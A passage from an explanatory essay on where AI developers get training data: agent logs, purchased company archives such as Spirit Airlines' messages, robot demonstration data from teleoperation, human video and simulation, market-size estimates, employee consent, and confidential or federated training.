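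These logs cover only the work that people already trust an agent to do, so they contain little about the hardest parts of a job. They also record the agent's own methods, so if it diagnoses outages badly, its logs are useful mainly where someone corrected it or a test showed that it had failed. Many large customers won't let developers keep the logs. One reader of Depue's essay expects most big companies with valuable data to insist on zero data retention, which means the developer stores nothing, and to change supplier if they suspect a breach.

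### The market in company archives

Developers can also buy what companies have already written. On 9 October 2026 Micro1 announced that it would spend $1 billion over 12 months on buying and licensing company data, with money from Citi and Hercules Capital. Micro1 wants material such as operating procedures, customer records, project histories and records of how teams make decisions (Constantin, 2026, *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*). It uses this material to build RL environments. Sellers must have more than 30 employees and material in English.

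These are some of the prices that buyers have reportedly paid or offered.

| Seller | Records | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A mid-sized company, to Micro1 | usually the company's whole archive | $100,000 to $2 million |
| A start-up that is closing, through SimpleClosure | code, documents, emails and Slack messages | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| Warmly, a start-up | meeting notes and emails | offers of up to $300,000, all refused |
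| Spirit Airlines, after it closed | about 100 million emails, 500 million Microsoft Teams messages and other records | $10 million bid by Google, $12.5 million by Micro1 |

The Micro1 range comes from the Business Insider report. Jacobs relays the figures for SimpleClosure in *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups*. SimpleClosure winds up start-ups and has arranged nearly 100 sales of their records. The offers to Warmly come from DonanımHaber's *İnternette veri tükendi, yapay zekâ e-postalara yöneldi*. At the prices in the first row, $1 billion would buy the records of 500 to 10,000 companies.

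Even a huge company archive adds little to the amount of text available for training. If Spirit's messages average 100 tokens each, they total about 60 billion tokens, under 0.2% of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on. At $10 million, they would cost about $22 per 100,000 words, the length of a book. Buyers are evidently paying for the kinds of text they get rather than the quantity. Realtid's *AI-bolag vill ha dina jobbmejl* reports particular demand for legal and accounting records, two of the fields in which Depue thinks models lack data.

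A company's archive can preserve more of how work was done than a published report does. During the checkout outage, the engineer would probably have told her colleagues that she had reversed the update and that the failures were continuing, so her messages would show the failed fix and when she tried it. They would not include the commands or screens unless she pasted them in. The recruitment company VanHack sold Micro1 its Slack messages, Google files, internal wiki and customer database, which together could let a buyer connect a discussion to the document it produced. By contrast, the marketing agency MyPortal Marketing sold design files and checklists, which are closer to finished work.

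Micro1 also sells archives as simulations. It freezes a company's records at a certain date and lets a model work from that point, with an inbox full of unfinished work. If the seller also supplies later records, a developer could compare the model's decisions with what happened next. But an archive has the same limit as Zheng's incident records. If the company refused a customer a refund, the archive can't show how the customer would have reacted to getting one.

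The companies that sell their records aren't a random sample either. Spirit went bankrupt, and SimpleClosure's sellers are shutting down. Their records probably contain many mistakes, which can be useful if someone labels them, but a model trained to imitate the staff might learn the habits of badly run companies. *Don't Delete Your Old Slack* (Small, 2026) reports that about 200 businesses a day sign up with Micro1 to explore a sale. The smaller ones rarely qualify because they have too little data, so a bakery's way of handling a late flour delivery, for example, may stay unrecorded.

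### Robots

Robots are the clearest case of missing data, because physical work such as folding a towel leaves no record of how it was done, while office work leaves files and messages. According to Understanding AI, the largest open set of robot demonstrations, ABC-130K, has 3,500 hours, less than two years of one person's full-time work. *HumanScale* (2026) puts all public robot data at about 20,000 hours.

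A robot's training data usually pairs what its cameras and sensors detect at one moment with the movement that should follow, such as a change in the angle of each joint. People can create these pairs by moving the robot through a task remotely, using controls or a virtual-reality headset. The data matches the robot's sensors and joints because it is recorded on the same robot that will be trained on it.

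Remote operation is expensive because every hour of data takes an hour of an operator's time, and even a cheap station costs about $20,000. The operator often can't feel the object, so the movements tend to be clumsy, and Construction Physics reports that only a fraction of the recordings are useful. *Ego Guidance* (2026) kept 66% of the data in DROID, a public collection, after removing failed attempts, recordings without movement and recordings without valid labels.

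Still, expense only partly explains why so little robot data exists. A large developer could afford to record a million hours in a year, which would take about 500 stations, costing $10 million in total, and 500 full-time operators. Variety may be the harder problem. A robot that has picked up the same cup 10,000 times in one laboratory has learned little about kitchens, and moving robots between thousands of homes is much more work than adding shifts in a warehouse.

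Some companies therefore record people without using a robot. Some give workers sensor gloves or exoskeletons, which make them move more like a robot and record the movement in detail. Others only film people. In May 2026 the start-up Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free, using cleaners who wore cameras under the brims of their caps. It planned to sell the recordings to robotics companies.

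Simulation needs no workers once someone has built the simulated world. OpenAI trained a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's Cube using the equivalent of 13,000 years of simulated practice. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, taught one to walk in simulation, then used the same program to make a real robot walk. This works because researchers can model walking fairly accurately. They are much worse at simulating friction, cloth, food and liquids, so a robot that handles these well in simulation may fail in the real world.

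Developers try to cover the gap between simulation and reality by randomly varying the simulation, so that real conditions fall within the simulated range. The Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of practice in 94,200 simulated environments, and its model could then do several tasks with a real robot, such as putting an apple on a plate. But the researchers used only rigid and jointed objects, and left tight-fitting parts, cloth and liquids for later work.

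Human demonstrations can make training in simulation much more efficient. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated hand never learned to hammer a nail when it was rewarded only for finishing the job. With extra rewards for steps such as touching the hammer, it learned in 50 hours. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and had better technique. The demonstrations gave it the first successes that reinforcement learning needs to get started.

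| Method | Cost | Scale | Fit to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operation | high, with a robot and an operator for every hour | about 20,000 public hours | exact |
| Gloves and exoskeletons | medium, with no robot but special equipment | limited by the equipment and paid workers | fairly close |
| First-person video | low | over 800,000 hours in one collection | loose, since a hand isn't a gripper |
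| Simulation | very low per hour, after the work of building it | thousands of years of practice | exact body, approximate physics |

Robots that do useful work may eventually supply more data than any of these. But companies first need a lot of data to build a robot that anyone wants to employ. Robots at work also tend to repeat one task under nearly the same conditions, so much of their data is redundant.

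### From human hands to robot grippers

The cheap method needs the most work afterwards. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, divides the conversion of first-person video into five steps:

1. A program reconstructs the position of the hand in three dimensions.
2. It translates the movements of the wrist and fingertips into movements the robot can make without exceeding its joints' limits or hitting anything.
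3. It removes the human hand from the picture and draws the robot in its place.
4. A simulator corrects movements that look right but wouldn't work physically.
5. The robot's model trains on the converted video together with real robot data.

Translating recorded hand movements into robot movements can discard a lot of detail. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) describes a collection that records the position of each hand and its finger joints as 28 numbers per frame. For a robot with simple grippers, the researchers keep the six numbers for the hand's position and direction and reduce the 22 finger angles to one number, the width of the gripper's opening. The remaining seven numbers are enough for learning to move a cup, but not for learning to turn a coin between the fingers.

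Human video is much more useful for training robots once it has been converted, because a path that a hand can follow may be wrong for a machine with a different weight and grip. In tests of a system called EgoEngine, which the survey cites, a robot that learned directly from human video succeeded 3% of the time. Adding a component for actions raised this to 43%, and the full conversion raised it to 51%.

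Another approach, LAPA, starts with video that has no action labels. It learns a small set of codes, each standing for the change between two frames, and a model is trained to predict the next code. A much smaller amount of labelled robot data then connects the codes to the robot's movements. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) reports that LAPA, after training on human video, beat a model pretrained on an established robot dataset.

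### Results with human video

*HubEgo-100K* includes a comparison from EgoMimic, a 2025 project. Two hours of robot data plus one hour of human video gave a score of 128, compared with 74 for three hours of robot data. The hour of human video contained 1,400 demonstrations, while an hour with the robot produced 135, so the mixture had about 1,670 demonstrations and the robot data alone had 405. The human video may have helped mainly because people work much faster without a robot, which is still a good reason to use it.

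In 2026, *HumanScale* went further, arguing that human video can be better than robot data for pretraining. *HubEgo-100K* also cites gains of 10 to 45 percentage points per task on real robots from a model called Being-H0. *ACE-Ego-0* (2026) tested a smaller addition of human video. A robot trained on 34 demonstrations swept up cubes in 1 of 10 trials. After the researchers added 419 human videos of the task, it succeeded in 4 of 10. The videos covered almost five times as much of the work surface, which may explain the improvement. But if the videos had made no difference, at least four of the five successes would still have fallen in the second set of trials by chance about 15% of the time.

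Developers still need robot data alongside human video. DexWild, another 2025 system, used human recordings from 93 different places and succeeded 68.5% of the time in new places, nearly four times as often as with robot data alone. But it performed worse when the share of human data was too high. *AtomEgo* (2026) combines about 1,560 hours of robot data with about 1,080 hours of first-person recordings, and adds a set in which people and robots perform the same tasks so that a model can connect the two. By subtraction, that set is only about 20 hours long. Developers may therefore need modest amounts of robot data for each new machine, while human recordings supply most of the variety.

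Annotating video costs money too. Ámbito's *Ali Ansari y Micro1* reports that Micro1 pays people $50 to $90 an hour to annotate videos for robotics. If an hour of video takes an hour to annotate by hand, even a million hours would cost $50 million to $90 million, several times the price of the remote-operation stations in the earlier calculation. Programs that label video automatically therefore matter as much here as they do for screens.

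### How much developers spend on data

Estimates of the whole market differ widely. Depue's figure of about $7 billion a year leaves out what developers spend on their own staff and projects. Gartner (2026), a research firm, includes a line for "AI data" in its forecast of worldwide AI spending.

| Year | Gartner's estimate for AI data |
|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.8 billion |
| 2026 | $3.1 billion |
| 2027 | $6.5 billion |

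Gartner updated the forecast in November to $3 billion for 2026 and $6 billion for 2027 (InfoCom, *Gartner*, 2026), so the gap remains.

Gartner's total for 2026 looks low, because three vendors' combined sales exceed it. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reports annualized sales of $2 billion for Mercor, over $1 billion for Handshake and $500 million for Micro1. Jacobs reports that Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending up to $1 billion on simulated workplaces alone.

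Differences in counting could explain much of this. The vendors' figures are gross sales, including what they pay the bankers, doctors and lawyers who do the work. Micro1 reportedly keeps only $150 million to $200 million of its $500 million. If Mercor and Handshake keep a similar share, the three companies' net sales would total $1 billion to $1.4 billion, which is within Gartner's figure.

The vendors' figures also annualize current sales instead of adding up a year's actual sales. Micro1's annualized revenue rose from $100 million to $500 million in eight months. If it grew at a constant percentage rate, its sales over those eight months were only about $170 million. In a fast-growing industry, annualized revenue can therefore be well above what customers spend in the calendar year.

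Gartner's release doesn't define what this line item covers, so it may count expert work or RL environments under AI services, a $586 billion category in 2026. Depue doesn't break down his $7 billion either. His larger estimate seems closer to what developers pay if experts and environments are included, but neither estimate is reliable enough to support a forecast of $100 billion by 2030. Gartner expects its measure to double in 2027. If it kept doubling for three more years, it would reach about $52 billion in 2030.

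By either estimate, data is a tiny part of total spending. Gartner expects about $1.4 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure in 2026, and even $7 billion is half a percent of that. The comparison is rough because infrastructure also includes the computers that run finished models for customers.

### Consent

Current and former staff whose messages are sold are unlikely to receive compensation or a vote on the sale, according to the Business Insider report. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, calls it an "ethically gray area" whether employees who accepted monitoring at work also agreed to the later sale of the data. The head of MyPortal Marketing said he had kept his team informed and heard no complaints, but employees may find it hard to complain to the person who pays them.

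The Spirit Airlines sale drew wider attention to the problem. IBTimes UK reports that on 8 October more than 120 members of the US Congress urged Google and Spirit to protect former employees' privacy. Google replied that it wasn't seeking personal information and that an independent third party would remove or disguise any in the data. Small reported in November that Spirit had sold the data for around $10 million.

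Brokers make similar promises. micro1's *Monetize your company's operational data* states that it removes personal information "when relevant", keeps each company's data separate, holds it only for an agreed time, and lets the seller check samples. Constantin adds that the company may use a program to rewrite some records so they resemble the originals less. But micro1's chief executive, Ali Ansari, admits that anonymisation isn't foolproof. Marc Rotenberg, who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told Forbes that workplace messages concern "identifiable people".

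Removing names is difficult partly because the names are useful. For a model to learn from an argument about a budget, the record has to show that the same person raised the objection on Monday and withdrew it on Wednesday, and that she was the finance director. A broker can replace her name with a code, but a company has only one finance director, so anyone who knows the company can identify her by her role. If the broker removes her role as well, she is harder to identify, but the record is less useful for training.

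A broker can delete its copy of the messages, and perhaps make its customers delete theirs, but a developer may already have trained a model on the messages. Removing what the model learned from them is much harder than deleting a file.

Companies also hold information that belongs to others. An accounting firm's archive contains its clients' figures, and a supplier may have sent prices under a confidentiality agreement that has no terms about AI. Some sellers may have no right to sell any of the data they offer. Nick Heiner of Surge AI, another training-data company, told Business Insider that a group had offered him a large company's code for millions of dollars. He concluded that the group didn't have the rights to it.

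### Why companies refuse

Many companies refuse to sell because of privacy and contracts. Price is another problem, because nobody knows yet what the records will be worth, and some sellers get only 48 hours to decide. Ryan Lock, who co-founded the broker Polyshares, compares the offers to those that early oil prospectors made to farmers who didn't know what lay under their land. But Micro1's revenue chief argues that early sellers earn a premium that later ones will miss. Both men profit from the trade. The reader who commented on Depue's essay claims that some publishers who licensed their text to OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 now regret doing so before they knew what it was worth.

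A company also has to consider how a model trained on its records could be used. Suppose a firm with yearly sales of $10 million accepts $500,000 for its archive. If the resulting model lets competitors undercut the firm by 5%, the firm loses the whole payment within a year and keeps losing money after that.

But refusing to sell helps a firm only if its knowledge is unusual. If 200 similar firms have already sold their records, the model will learn the trade anyway, and a firm that refuses gains nothing by giving up $500,000. Ordinary records should therefore become easy to buy, while the most distinctive ones stay private. Micro1's prices fit this pattern, since it pays more than $1 million only for highly unique data. If the most valuable missing data is knowledge that only a few companies have, the market will be slowest to supply it.

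### Training on data that stays with its owner

Some companies might let developers train on their records if they could keep control of them. Depue mentions "confidential training" in a list of ideas but doesn't develop it. In one form, the training program runs on hardware that keeps the records encrypted except inside a sealed part of the chip, and the chip can prove to the company which program is running. The developer receives the trained model but never sees the records.

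In another form, called federated learning, the developer sends each company a copy of the model instead of collecting its data. The company trains the copy on its own computers and returns only the changes to the model's parameters, which the developer combines with those from other companies. FlexOlmo, a 2025 design from the Allen Institute for AI, gives data owners more control. Each owner trains a separate module alongside a shared public model, and the developer can switch that module off if the owner later withdraws, which partly solves the problem of deletion.

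None of these methods by itself stops a model from memorising a secret and repeating it to a stranger. A technique called differential privacy can limit this by adding random noise during training. It guarantees that

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

Here D and D′ are two data sets that differ only in one person's records, M is the training procedure, and S is any set of models that might result. If ε is 0.1, including someone's records makes any outcome at most about 11% more likely, so the model reveals very little about that person. Adding more noise gives a smaller ε and usually a worse model.

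The guarantee works well when the same pattern appears in many people's records. A model can learn how accountants close the books at the end of a month without depending on any one accountant's records. But a trade secret may appear in thousands of one company's messages, so protecting it would require D and D′ to differ by the company's whole archive. The model would then have to come out almost the same whether or not the company took part, so it couldn't learn much that only that company knows.

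Companies can avoid this conflict by training and keeping a private copy of the model, much as the reader of Depue's essay suggested. The company gets an assistant trained on its undocumented procedures that competitors can't use. But this doesn't improve the developer's general model, and a single company may have too few records for today's training methods.
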